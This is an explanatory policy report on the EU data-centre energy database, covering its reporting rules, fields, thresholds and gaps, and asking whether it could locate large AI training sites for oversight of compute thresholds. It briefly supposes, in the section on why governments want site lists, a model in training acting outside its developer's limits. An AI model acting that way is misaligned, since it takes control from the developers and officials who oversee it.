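# The EU data-centre energy database as a possible register of large AI training sites

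## The EU data-centre database and why it could matter for AI

The European Commission runs a database of data centres in the EU. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment must report figures on energy, water and computing capacity to it every year. Lawmakers wanted these figures to measure the sector's environmental performance, but the database is also the closest thing the EU has to a list of its large computing facilities. Since developers train the largest AI models in large data centres, it might help a government learn where that training happens.

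### Data centres, power and energy

A data centre is a facility that houses computer servers for running online services and storing data (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils energy rating scheme for data centres amid rise in emissions*, 2026). It also contains storage devices and network equipment, along with the cooling, batteries and back-up generators that keep everything running. Data centres range from a few rooms in an office building to a group of purpose-built halls. In a colocation data centre, the operator supplies space, power and cooling, while customers install and manage their own equipment, so the operator may know little about what the equipment is used for.

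A data centre's electricity use can be described in terms of power or energy, which people often confuse. Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity, in kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts). Energy is the amount it draws over a period, in kilowatt-hours or megawatt-hours (MWh). A facility that draws a steady 10 MW uses 10 MWh every hour and 87,600 MWh in a year. Power therefore gives a rough idea of how much equipment can run at once, and energy gives a rough idea of how heavily that equipment was used over the period.

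The totals for Europe show the gap between capacity and consumption. EU data centres had a capacity of 12 gigawatts (12,000 MW) in 2025 and should reach 28 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026). Drawing the full 12 gigawatts all year would use about 105 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a million MWh). Actual consumption in 2024 was around 68 TWh, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure cited in The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The ratio of roughly two-thirds is imprecise because the years differ and the two counts may not cover the same equipment, but neither capacity nor consumption can be safely inferred from the other.

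The 500 kW threshold covers only part of a site's power. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), or the 2024 Regulation, defines "installed information technology power demand" as the total nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, excluding cooling and lighting. A site whose computers run at full load therefore draws more from the grid than its installed IT power, while a site with half its servers idle may draw much less.

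### Accelerators and training compute

Ordinary servers rely on general-purpose processors, which handle varied instructions quickly but relatively few at a time. An accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), performs thousands of simple arithmetic operations at once, and AI models consist largely of such operations. On its data-centre web page, the European Commission cites the IEA's estimate that data centres use 415 TWh a year worldwide, about 1.5% of all electricity. It also gives a projection of about 945 TWh by 2030, with computing on accelerators, mostly for AI, as the main cause of the increase.

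A developer trains a model by running large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, a little at each step. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerator chips working together for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results continually, so the developer links them through fast networks. During inference, the everyday use of the finished model, a single request occupies only a small group of chips for a short time, and a company can spread its requests over many sites.

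Training and inference are hard to separate in practice, partly because the same accelerators can do both. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, also consists largely of inference. The model produces trial answers, and the developer's software scores them and adjusts the weights accordingly. It therefore makes more sense to define an AI training site as a facility with enough linked accelerators to train a large model, whatever they are currently used for.

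Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. The total is a simple product:

training compute = number of accelerators × operations per second that each sustains × seconds of training

Suppose an accelerator sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server's power. Ten thousand of them would draw 14 MW and take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. Two thousand would draw 2.8 MW and take about 145 days. Both runs would use the same energy, roughly 9,700 MWh. An inspector who knew a site's energy use and had a good idea of its chips could therefore estimate how much arithmetic the site might have done in a year. The inspector could not tell from the energy figure whether that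 arithmetic was used to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

### How the database arose

The scheme began with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), the Energy Efficiency Directive or EED, which dates from September 2023. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its national law. Article 12 of the EED requires member states to make data-centre owners and operators publish performance data, and requires the Commission to set up a European database. The Commission set out the details in the 2024 Regulation, which it adopted in March 2024. This is a delegated act, a rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an EU law and that Parliament and Council may object to but not amend. Operators had to send their first reports by 15 September 2024 and their second by 15 May 2025, and reports have been due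 every 15 May since. A regulation binds operators directly, so the Government of Ireland, in *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*, told Irish operators to report while Ireland was still writing Article 12 into its own law. On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a second delegated act, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), or the 2026 Regulation, which adds a public label for each reporting data centre. Parliament and Council have two months to object, and Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) gives 15 August 2027 as the expected date of the first labels.

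### Why a government might want to know where the sites are

Much of what governments know about the training of large models comes from the developers. Officials could check those statements against a list of sites. If a developer declared that it had trained a model on 2,000 of the illustrative accelerators above in sixty days, the hardware could have performed about 4 × 10^24 operations. If the model appeared to have needed several times as much, officials would have reason to ask whether the developer had used more chips, a longer run or a second site. A list could also reveal a large cluster that no developer had mentioned, which officials could not find by asking about the clusters they already know.

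If thieves copied a model's weights from a site, or a model in training began to act outside the limits its developer had set, officials would want an address, a telephone number and the name of someone with the authority to disconnect machines, all on the same day. A yearly energy report is poorly suited to this. Each report covers the previous calendar year, so the operator of a facility that opened in January 2026 need not file anything on it until 15 May 2027.

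Grid planning is the least speculative reason. A large data centre can need as much power as a town, and the network company has to know where the demand will arise, how large it will be and roughly how flexible it is. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the servers train models or stream films. The EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The Commission is also drafting a model agreement between public authorities, data-centre operators, grid operators and energy suppliers, which Legal 500 expects to cover grid planning and connection.

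A register of large AI training sites could help enforce rules that depend on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer. An authority applying this threshold would want evidence besides the developer's own count. Knowing which facilities could reach 10^25 FLOP within a few months would at least narrow down where such models could have been trained.

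A register of European data centres would cover only training that takes place inside the EU. Compute thresholds apply to models, and a developer can train a model in the United States or the Gulf and then sell it in Europe without the training run appearing in the register. The strength of the case for a register therefore depends on how much of the EU's planned new capacity goes to AI. Officials could also look for the same information in other sources, such as building permits, grid-connection requests, chip sales or satellite images, but operators already have to report to the database every year in a common format.

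The Commission built the database for only one of these purposes, energy planning. Lawmakers gave their reasons in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the recitals call for data on energy performance, water footprint and "demand-side flexibility", meaning a site's ability to change when it uses electricity. The things to be measured are the efficiency of energy use and cooling, renewable energy, the reuse of waste heat, carbon and freshwater. The recitals also name "evidence-based planning and decision making" as a use for the data. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum to the 2024 Regulation adds the aims of comparing data centres and encouraging more efficient designs. The 2024 Regulation contains no provision on AI models, their developers or their training.

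Even for energy, lawmakers had only estimates. The directive's recitals give EU data-centre consumption as 76.8 TWh in 2018, with a forecast of 98.5 TWh by 2030, yet the IEA's figure for 2024 is only 68 TWh. Consumption is unlikely to have fallen, so the two estimates probably count different things. A government that doesn't know to within 10 TWh how much electricity its data centres use is some way from knowing which of them train AI models. Annual reports from operators are a sensible way to measure energy use, but whether they also help identify AI training sites depends on reporting details that nobody chose with AI in mind.

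### Four tests for a register

A register of AI training sites has to meet four conditions, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. A colocation data centre has 20 MW of installed IT power. An AI developer rents most of it and fills the halls with its own accelerators.

To serve as a register of large AI training sites, the database must include every relevant site. Each site must fall within the reporting duty, and its operator must actually report. Gaps do more harm here than in energy statistics. A statistician who lacks data on a tenth of the sites can estimate it from the rest, but an official looking for a particular cluster may find that it is missing, and a developer who wants to avoid attention has a reason to keep it out of the database. Late reporting also creates gaps, because a site that appears a year after opening may already have finished a training run.

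Next, each site has to be identifiable, so an entry should show which building it describes, where the building is and who runs it. Even accurate national totals don't provide this, because 300 MW of installed power in a country could mean one very large site or 600 small ones. In the colocation case, an official needs the customer's name as well as the operator's, because the AI developer is the customer.

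The third test concerns the computing equipment. A 20 MW hall of accelerators and a 20 MW hall of ordinary web servers have the same installed IT power and may use similar amounts of energy. To distinguish them, the database entry would have to give the type and number of accelerators, and preferably indicate how the operator or customer has linked them. An official applying a compute threshold needs this information, although a grid planner does not.

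Finally, an entry is useful only if the right people can see it, and who they are depends on the purpose. A network company needs figures for its own region, an incident team needs contact details at short notice, and an AI regulator needs the description of the chips. Full publication would satisfy all of them, but it would also show thieves and saboteurs where developers keep valuable models, and let competitors see each other's capacity. The 2024 Regulation obliges the European Commission and the member states to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential, so an official who needs an entry could be unable to see it, even if it is complete and accurate.

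## Which facilities must report, and what counts as one

Operators must report on any data centre in the EU with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, unless it serves only defence or civil protection. Large AI training sites easily exceed the size threshold. Deciding what counts as one data centre is harder, because a cluster that its developer runs as a single machine can appear in the database as several entries.

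The 2024 Regulation binds operators in every member state, but national law sets the penalties for ignoring it. The European Data Centre Association, an industry body, therefore concludes in *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024) that a country that has not transposed the directive probably has no penalty for failing to report. Member states may add to the reporting duty but not reduce it. Germany, for example, sets its threshold by a site's "net connected power" instead of its installed IT power, so more data centres have to report there.

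### The 500 kW threshold

The European Commission's 2024 Regulation bases the threshold on installed IT power demand, which is the total nominal power of the computing equipment. Nominal power does not depend on use, so an idle cluster counts in full. The size of the grid connection does not matter, so an empty hall adds nothing to the total.

The Regulation also defines a "rated information technology load", the maximum load of computing equipment that the site's power distribution and cooling can handle while providing the desired service availability. If a colocation operator builds a hall with power and cooling for 20 MW of equipment, and customers have so far brought in 6 MW, the installed figure is 6 MW and the rated figure is 20 MW. An operator that cannot determine the installed figure may report the rated one, as long as it indicates which it has used. This is most likely to happen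 in colocation, where customers bring their own machines. In this example, it would overstate the installed load more than threefold.

The permission to substitute rated load for installed power appears in the annex on reported figures, but Article 1, which sets the threshold, refers only to installed power. So it is unclear whether an operator that does not know its customers' total installed power may use rated load to decide whether it has to report.

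If installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average, presumably weighted by time. A site with 2 MW of ordinary servers that gains 20 MW of accelerators at the start of November 2026 would report about 5.3 MW for 2026, although it would end the year with 22 MW. The full 22 MW would first appear in the report for 2027, due in May 2028, eighteen months after the accelerators arrived.

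National guidance can make the definition even less clear. The Government of Ireland describes installed IT power as the power needed to run data-centre operations, including "the necessary associated equipment". An operator could take that to include cooling, which the Regulation excludes. A site with 400 kW of servers and 150 kW of cooling would then exceed the threshold, even though it falls below it under the Regulation's wording.

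Such borderline cases hardly matter for AI training. At the illustrative figure of 1.4 kW per accelerator used earlier, 500 kW powers about 360 chips, which would need more than two years to perform 10^25 operations. Sites that could train a large model in a few months are therefore far above the threshold, and the Commission would not need to lower it to include them.

### Why the operator reports and the customer does not

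Article 12 covers both owners and operators, but the Commission made operators alone responsible for reporting to the database. The 2024 Regulation recognises three types of data centre, and the differences lie in who runs the computers and for whom:

- In an enterprise data centre, a company runs the whole site, and the only purpose is to meet its own computing needs. An AI developer that trains models on its own machines in its own building would normally fit here.
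- In a colocation data centre, the computers belong to the customers, and the operator runs only what surrounds them.
- In a co-hosting data centre, the operator provides the computers as well as the building, and customers run their software on them. A cloud company that rents out accelerators by the hour would fit this description.

If a site does more than one of these things, the operator chooses the type that matches the site's main operation. The operator must also indicate if a colocation site offers co-hosting or a co-hosting site offers colocation.

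The same AI developer can have a reporting duty at one site and none at another, even if the machines and the training are identical. If it leases an entire building and fills it with accelerators, but the landlord still runs the power and cooling, the building is a colocation data centre with a single customer, and the landlord reports. If the developer takes over managing the whole site, it becomes an enterprise operator and must report the site itself.

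Making the operator responsible is sensible for an energy scheme, because the operator runs the cooling and usually has the meters, and one report can cover the cooling for a building with fifty customers. EUDCA expects operators to have the energy data already, but points out that colocation operators lack access to their customers' equipment and traffic data. The Regulation lets operators collect the missing figures from customers, if necessary through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism". As EUDCA notes, operators do not have to set one up, and the Regulation has no provision to make customers cooperate. An AI developer with 15 MW of accelerators in someone else's building therefore has no duty to report, and the building's operator may be unable to describe the machines even if it wants to.

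### How a report reaches the database

If a member state has its own reporting scheme, the operator files there and the data pass to the European database. Otherwise, the operator files directly with the European database through reportENER, the Commission's online reporting platform. In September 2024 only Germany and the Netherlands collected data through their own schemes, according to Dietrich's *EED reporting limps out of the gate* (2024), a briefing from the data-centre standards body Uptime Institute.

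Even operators that file directly in the European database start with the national authorities. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Frequently asked questions on the European database on data centres* (2024), each country has a coordinator who adds the operator to a list of reporting companies. Someone at the operator then logs in with an EU Login, the general account for Commission services, and asks to represent that company. The coordinator approves the request. A company needs one account per country, covering all its data centres there, so a company with sites in four countries has to deal with four coordinators.

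Each data centre also has a ReferenceID, a unique identifier that should stay the same from year to year even if the site's name or its operator's details change. This makes it one of the database's more useful features for following a site over time. The European Commission suggests a format such as LU-0001-001, where the letters stand for the country (here Luxembourg), the middle number for the operator and the last number for the data centre. Member states can use a different format or let operators choose their own identifiers.

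Operators can enter figures by hand or upload a file, and they can edit their entries until the coordinator submits the country's data. Submission freezes the figures so that officials can check them. Until the Commission closes the year, the coordinator can reopen reporting to allow corrections.

This procedure depends on the coordinator and the operator knowing about each other. The Commission expects each country to keep a list of the operators that must report, and asks the coordinator and the operator to talk before the operator applies for an account. If an operator doesn't come forward and its country's coordinator doesn't know about it, it may have no account, identifier or entry.

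Registration was also slow in the first round, in 2024. Days before the September deadline, the European Commission told operators not to file until they had their identifiers, which most countries were not yet ready to issue. Dietrich reported that neither the Commission nor any member state except Germany and the Netherlands was enforcing the deadline, and he expected the round to run into 2025. The Commission has since published a newer manual and guide, dated September 2025, and a list of national contact points, dated March 2026.

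A country with its own scheme can ask for the data before the EU deadline of 15 May. German operators, for example, have to report by 31 March.

### One data centre or several

In the recitals to the 2024 Regulation, the European Commission explains that an operator files one report for each data centre, whether it consists of one structure or a group of structures. Data centres in different physical locations need separate reports, even within the same country. A park or campus is "a facility that houses more than one data centre", and the operator of each data centre on it files separately.

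The Regulation sets no test of distance, shared power supply or network links for deciding whether neighbouring buildings are one data centre (a "group of structures") or several data centres on a campus. The answer may therefore depend on how the operator describes its own site.

Imagine a campus with four buildings. Operator A runs buildings 1 and 2, each with 30 MW of installed IT power. Operator B runs building 3, also with 30 MW, and building 4, a small hall with 400 kW of storage and office servers. An AI developer rents buildings 1, 2 and 3 and links its accelerators into one 90 MW cluster. The two operators could report in different ways:

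| How the operators count | Operator A's entries | Operator B's entries | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator treats its buildings as one data centre | 60 MW | 30.4 MW | 2 |
| Each building is a separate data centre | 30 MW and 30 MW | 30 MW | 3 |

If every building is a separate data centre, building 4 does not have to be reported because it is below 500 kW. The operators could also make different choices. The 90 MW cluster does not appear as one entry in any of these cases, because operators A and B each have to file for what they run.

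An official who found only one of the 30 MW entries would underestimate the cluster by a factor of three. With the illustrative accelerators, a 30 MW site would take about 135 days to perform 10^26 operations, while the full 90 MW cluster would take about 45. Under the Commission's suggested format, operator A's two entries would share an operator number, so the official could easily group them, but operator B's entry would have a different number. The official might notice that the sites are in the same municipality, but would need another source to learn that they have the same customer and work as one machine.

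The same problem arises on a larger scale if a developer links data centres in different towns for a single training run, because the rule on physical locations requires a separate entry for each, even if one operator runs them all.

Splitting a site into parts below 500 kW could let a small operator with a few scattered server rooms avoid reporting altogether, but it is not a realistic option for a large AI site. A 90 MW cluster would have to be split into more than 180 separate data centres, each with a plausible claim not to belong to a group of structures.

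### Exempt, planned and new sites

Article 12(2) of the EED exempts data centres that serve defence and civil protection. The wording covers sites "used for" these purposes and sites "providing their services exclusively" for them, but the grammar leaves unclear whether "exclusively" applies to both. EUDCA reads it as applying to both, so a site is exempt only if it serves no other purpose. On this reading, a commercial data centre with an army customer among its clients still has to report, while a ministry of defence could train a model in its own facility without the site appearing in the database.

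Article 12(1) also makes an exception for information that EU or national law protects as a trade or business secret. EUDCA takes this to mean that operators need not report such information, and expects that member states could widen the category. The European Commission takes a narrower view in the recitals to the 2024 Regulation, where the exception only prevents publication. The Commission's reading fits the scheme better, since the Regulation requires officials to keep individual entries confidential, which would be largely unnecessary if operators could withhold sensitive figures.

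The duty to report begins when a data centre starts operating, which the Regulation dates from the month it starts providing IT services. A site under construction therefore has no duty to report, and a planned 100 MW AI campus may already have land, a grid connection and an order for chips without appearing in the database.

The 2026 Regulation would allow some of these sites to appear voluntarily. It keeps the 500 kW threshold for compulsory reporting, but operators of smaller data centres could choose to take part in the rating scheme. Operators of sites that have not yet opened could also take part, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek trade-press report on the adopted text. These operators would submit the values they plan or expect to achieve after two calendar years of operation, and would have to submit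 real data from the first year of operation onwards.

Officials could learn about a site from a voluntary early entry before the site runs anything, which no compulsory report allows. But the operators most likely to volunteer are those who want a good rating to show customers or planning authorities. A developer who wants to keep a new cluster quiet can wait until reporting is compulsory. The forecast would also describe how the operator hopes the site will perform two years after opening, and plans for large data centres often change before then.

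The reporting calendar adds a further delay after a site opens. If a data centre starts operating on 1 January 2026 and its operator files on the last permitted day, 15 May 2027, the report arrives 499 days, or about sixteen and a half months, after the opening. Its newest information, from 31 December 2026, is by then four and a half months old. The operator of a site that opens on 1 December 2026 must file by the same deadline, only five and a half months after opening, but that first report covers just one month of operation.

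The information then gets older until the next report. Just before the May 2028 deadline, the latest compulsory entry for the January site still covers 2026, so even its newest figures are more than sixteen months old. This delay is tolerable for energy statistics but far too long for an official who wants to know about training while it is happening. A site with ten thousand of the illustrative accelerators could complete seventeen training runs of 10^25 operations, one after another, in the 499 days before its first report is due.

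## What each report contains

An operator's report has 31 items. Seven describe the data centre and 24 are measurements, mostly of energy and water. Only one item is meant to measure the servers' computing capacity, and it works much better for ordinary servers than for accelerators.

Annex I of the 2024 Regulation lists the descriptive items, Annex II lists the measurements, and Annex III combines some of the measurements into four ratios. The table shows the items that apply until the 2026 Regulation takes effect, and some related items share a row. In the first reporting round, operators could leave out certain measurements for technical reasons.

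| Field | Unit or form | What the operator gives |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Text | The data centre's usual name |
| Owner and operator | Text | Names and contact details of both |
| Location | Code | The municipality |
| Type | Category | Enterprise, colocation or co-hosting; one structure or a group |
| Start of operation | Year and month | When IT services began |
| Electrical redundancy | Level, such as N+1 | Spare equipment at high voltage, low voltage and rack level |
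| Cooling redundancy | Level, such as N+1 | Spare equipment at room and rack level |
| Installed IT power demand | kW | Nominal power of the computing equipment, averaged over the year |
| Total floor area | m² | All floors of the data centre |
| Computer room floor area | m² | Rooms with servers, storage and network equipment |
| Total energy consumption | kWh | Energy entering the site, with a separate figure for back-up generators |
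| IT energy consumption | kWh | Energy supplied to the computing equipment |
| Grid functions | Information | Whether the site provides services that support the grid |
| Average battery capacity | kW | Battery power on offer to the grid |
| Total water input | m³ | All water entering the site for its operation |
| Potable water input | m³ | Drinking-quality water only |
| Waste heat reused | kWh | Heat that replaces other energy outside the site |
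| Average waste heat temperature | °C | Temperature of the fluid that has cooled the equipment |
| Average intake air setpoint | °C | Target temperature of the air going into the equipment |
| Refrigerants | Names | Types in the computer rooms' cooling equipment |
| Cooling degree days | Degree-days | How warm the local weather was, relative to 21°C |
| Total renewable energy | kWh | Sum of the next three sources |
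| Renewable energy by source | kWh, three figures | Guarantees of origin, power purchase agreements, on-site generation |
| Server capacity | SERT score, no unit | Sum of the servers' benchmark results |
| Storage capacity | Petabytes | Raw capacity of all drives in the storage equipment |
| Bandwidth | Gigabytes per second, two figures | Contracted capacity for incoming and outgoing traffic |
| Data traffic | Exabytes, two figures | Data that entered and left during the year |

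### Finding the site from its entry

The location field contains a Local Administrative Unit code, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, uses for municipalities and similar areas. The code is almost as good as an address in a rural municipality with one data centre, but in a large city it could match dozens of buildings. Operators do not have to give a street address or coordinates, so an official who wanted to visit a site would have to work from its name or contact the owner or operator. The report lists the owner and operator separately, which helps if an investor owns the building and a specialist company runs it.

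The redundancy fields describe how much spare equipment protects the site from a failure. N is the number of units the site needs under normal conditions, so a site that needs four cooling units would report N+1 if it has five and 2N if it has eight. An incident team could use these fields to learn how many separate systems keep a hall running, but the entry contains no wiring plan or emergency contact.

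### Where operators measure energy

Total energy includes electricity, fuels and any other energy the site uses for cooling. Operators measure it where it enters the data centre, before the switchgear that transfers the site between supplies.

Measured IT energy depends more on where the meter is. Electricity usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries cover short outages, and then through power distribution units before it reaches the machines. A diagram in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) shows three measurement points along this path: category 1 at the UPS, category 2 at the distribution unit and category 3 at the connection to the computing equipment. The 2024 Regulation requires measurement at category 1, so energy lost in the cables and distribution units after the UPS counts as IT energy.

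If a site has no UPS, its operator may measure at the distribution units or at another point that it specifies. The Regulation contains no instructions for sites where only some of the equipment is behind a UPS. An operator could put its storage and network equipment on batteries and connect its accelerators directly to the grid supply, since a developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. If the operator then measured only at the UPS, it would leave out most of the site's IT energy.

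Operators must keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, so an inspector who doubts a figure could check where it came from years after the operator filed it.

### Water, heat and renewable supply

Total water input covers water for cooling, power, security and the computers. The operator also reports how much of it was potable. Heat counts as reused only if it leaves the site and replaces energy someone else would have needed, so heat that helps to cool the data centre does not count.

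Operators report renewable energy separately for three sources: guarantees of origin, power purchase agreements and generation at the site, such as rooftop solar panels. A guarantee of origin certifies that a producer generated a given amount of renewable electricity. The data centre buys the certificate and retires it so that nobody else can use it. A power purchase agreement is a contract with a generator, usually for several years. Two data centres may therefore have the same renewable total even though one financed a new wind farm and the other bought certificates from an existing one.

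The grid fields cover services such as moving demand away from peak hours. The Commission chose kilowatts as the unit for battery capacity, so the figure shows how much power the batteries can deliver at once but not how long they can sustain it, which a grid planner would also need to know.

### The four ratios and a worked example

The four formulas in Annex III are short:

- Power usage effectiveness: PUE = total energy ÷ IT energy
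- Water usage effectiveness: WUE = total water input ÷ IT energy
- Energy reuse factor: ERF = waste heat reused ÷ total energy
- Renewable energy factor: REF = total renewable energy ÷ total energy

The formula for water usage effectiveness (WUE) divides water in cubic metres by IT energy in megawatt-hours. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres and a megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so the figure is the same in litres per kilowatt-hour.

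A hypothetical data centre has 20 MW of installed IT power. In one year its computers use 140 GWh (140,000 MWh), the whole site uses 168 GWh, and 28,000 cubic metres of water enter it. Its PUE is 168 ÷ 140 = 1.2, so for every kilowatt-hour its computers use, the site uses another 0.2 for cooling, losses and everything else. Its WUE is 28,000 ÷ 140,000 = 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the site also sends 16.8 GWh of heat to a district heating network and gets 126 GWh from renewable sources, its ERF is 0.1 and its REF is 0.75.

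Dividing 140,000 MWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average IT load of about 16 MW, or 80% of installed power. Equipment often draws less than its nominal power even when it is busy, so this figure does not mean that a fifth of the machines were idle. The average also does not show when the machines were working. The operator reports annual totals and no peak load, so the entry would be the same whether the site drew 16 MW throughout the year or 20 MW for 292 days and nothing for the rest.

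PUE also measures the building's efficiency better than the computers'. If the operator switches off idle servers, saving 20 GWh of IT energy and 2 GWh of cooling, total consumption falls from 168 to 146 GWh. But PUE rises from 1.2 to about 1.22, because IT energy falls by a larger share than overhead does. Comparing energy use with computing output would avoid this problem, but would require a good measure of that output.

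### How the server-capacity indicator works

The Commission's measure of server capacity relies on the Server Efficiency Rating Tool (SERT), a benchmark from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, an industry body. SERT runs small test programs that put the server's processor, memory and storage under different levels of load. It records how much work the server does and how much power it draws. The 2024 Regulation uses the performance result, called "active state performance", not the efficiency score.

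The operator adds up the values for all its servers. A site with 1,000 servers rated at 50 and 500 rated at 80 has a capacity of 90,000, the same as a site with 1,800 servers rated at 50. Only the total goes into the database, so an official cannot work out how many servers a site has or which models they are.

Operators rarely need to run the benchmark themselves. Regulation 2019/424, which sets the EU's ecodesign rules for servers and storage products, requires manufacturers to declare performance values for certain configurations. An operator can interpolate from these, ask the manufacturer for a value or look up the processor's part number in a table based on many SERT results. It can also estimate a value from a large set of measurements if a recognised method exists. Failing that, it uses the declared configuration closest to its own. Two operators with identical machines could therefore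 get somewhat different totals.

Operators must report the indicator only for new servers installed after the 2024 Regulation took effect, which EUDCA dates to 6 June 2024. A site with 15 MW of older servers and 5 MW of newer ones may report the capacity of the newer ones alone. The operator must also estimate what percentage of the computer room floor area the figure covers, but floor area is a poor guide to computing capacity because racks of accelerators can take up a small part of a room and use most of its power.

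This minimum matters less for large AI sites than for older data centres. If a site opened in 2025 with only new machines, the duty covers all of them. It is less clear whether "new" includes used servers moved from another site.

Colocation operators have some extra room to estimate. If they have values for at least 90% of the installed power of their new servers, they may extrapolate to the rest. In a 20 MW hall with only new equipment, a customer with 1.6 MW of accelerators (more than 1,100 at the illustrative 1.4 kW each) could supply no data, and the operator could still calculate a total.

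Server and storage capacity describe the equipment in place on 31 December, while installed IT power is an average over the year. The site from the previous section that added 20 MW of accelerators in November would report 5.3 MW of installed power alongside the capacity of all 22 MW of equipment, so dividing one figure by the other would give a misleading result. The Regulation also specifies 31 December "of the reporting year", although reports cover the year before. Taken literally, this would require an operator filing in May 2027 to describe equipment as it will be seven months later. The Commission presumably means the end of the year that the report covers.

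### What happens to accelerators

The 2024 Regulation has no separate rule for accelerators. Operators add up scores for "servers", as Regulation 2019/424 defines them, so they would not have to count a machine outside that definition. For a machine within it, the result depends on how the operator finds the score.

The problem is clearest in the table of processor part numbers, because it lists CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server. For example, an ordinary server might draw 0.8 kW and score 80, while a second server with the same CPUs and eight accelerators draws 11.2 kW. If the operator looks up the CPUs, both servers get a score of 80.

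A 20 MW hall could hold 25,000 of the ordinary servers, with a total score of 2 million, or about 1,790 of the accelerator servers, with a total score of about 143,000. The accelerator hall could do far more of the arithmetic that AI training needs, but its reported capacity would be one-fourteenth as large.

A value from the manufacturer might be better. The Regulation accepts SERT performance "or equivalent" without defining an equivalent. If the manufacturer's test leaves the accelerators idle, the score will reflect little or none of their performance. If the test uses them, the score may be informative, but officials could not safely add it to ordinary SERT scores or compare it with another site's total. Officials could not convert either score into training compute.

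### Storage and data traffic

Storage capacity is easier to interpret. The operator adds up the raw capacity of the solid-state and hard drives in its storage equipment, in petabytes (one petabyte is a million gigabytes). As with servers, operators are required to count only new equipment installed since the Regulation took effect, and colocation operators may extrapolate from 90% of that equipment.

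For data traffic, operators report the bandwidth they have arranged and the amount of data that passed through. They can take these figures from their own measurements, their customers or telecommunications companies. The figures cover only data entering or leaving the computer room, so they exclude traffic between accelerators in the same room.

### What operators never have to report

If an AI developer rented the whole 20 MW site in the worked example, the landlord would not have to name the developer or even report how many customers the site has.

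The landlord also would not have to report the make, model or number of the accelerators. The site's 140 GWh would be enough for about fourteen training runs of 10^25 operations on the example chips used earlier, but an official could not confirm from the entry that the hall contained such chips.

Operators do not report how their machines are linked, so an official could not tell one large cluster from many small groups of machines that a cloud company rents to different customers.

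Finally, the report has no field for workload, so operators cannot indicate whether a site is used for training, inference or something else, or whether that use changed during the year.

### What the 2026 Regulation changes

The 2026 Regulation would change several definitions. Operators would have to measure IT energy closer to the computing equipment, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). If 2% of the IT energy in the worked example is lost between the UPS and the machines, moving the meter past those losses would reduce the IT figure from 140 to 137.2 GWh and raise PUE from 1.2 to about 1.22, with no change at the site. Officials would need to allow for this when comparing reports from before and after the amendment.

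The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (March 2026) would replace potable water input with freshwater input. National Law Review points out that the reported figure could then include freshwater that is not fit to drink, such as untreated river water. The draft would also replace total water with freshwater in the WUE formula. If 8,000 of the example site's 28,000 cubic metres were seawater, its WUE would fall from 0.2 to about 0.14. Operators would use their country's legal definition of freshwater if it had one, so identical sites in two countries could report different amounts.

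The draft formula also appears to have a unit error. It uses kilowatt-hours for IT energy but cubic metres for water, which would give the example site a WUE of 0.0002 before subtracting any seawater. The water would have to be in litres for WUE values to fit the draft's rating scale, which runs from 0.1 to 1.0.

Nuclear power was more contentious. Giordano and Pollet's *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (2026) reported in June that the Commission had postponed the label amid a dispute over nuclear power's role. The March draft had no fields for nuclear energy, and their addition is the main change in the final version, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). Operators would report nuclear energy from guarantees of origin, purchase agreements and on-site sources, as they already do for renewables. They would also report total low-emission energy, and the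 original four ratios would gain a fifth, the low-emission energy factor. If the new ratio works like the renewable one, the example site would have a renewable factor of 0.75 and a low-emission factor of 0.875 if it bought 21 GWh of nuclear energy on top of its 126 GWh of renewables.

The data-traffic fields would be removed, according to National Law Review. The European Commission had already proposed deleting them in March, without changing the server and storage indicators. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft for not addressing the efficiency of IT infrastructure. An operator could still get a good PUE with inefficient or idle servers, and the draft did not clarify how to score accelerators.

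Two smaller proposals in the March draft would matter to anyone trying to find or monitor a site. The first would replace the municipality code with the code of a NUTS 3 region, a statistical area that usually contains many municipalities, so officials would have a larger area to search. The second would widen the separate figure for back-up generators to cover all non-renewable generation on site. A data centre that ran its own gas turbines every day would have to report how much of its energy came from them, which a grid company could not learn from its own meters.

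The draft also tightened the rules on renewable certificates. Where a country offers certificates with enough detail, operators would have to match them to their consumption in fifteen-minute periods and buy them from the same electricity market zone. The generating plant could be no more than ten years old, except under existing long-term contracts. Mondaq reports that the final text attaches conditions on time, geography and plant age to the indicators for new energy capacity. To match certificates to each fifteen-minute period, an operator would need a detailed record of when its site used electricity, though it would report only the annual total.

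## How many facilities report, and how reliable the figures are

In the first reporting round, operators filed figures for 770 data centres, about 35% of the number researchers expected in the EU. Six countries supplied no usable data. Most entries had energy figures, but many contained impossible values, especially for installed power.
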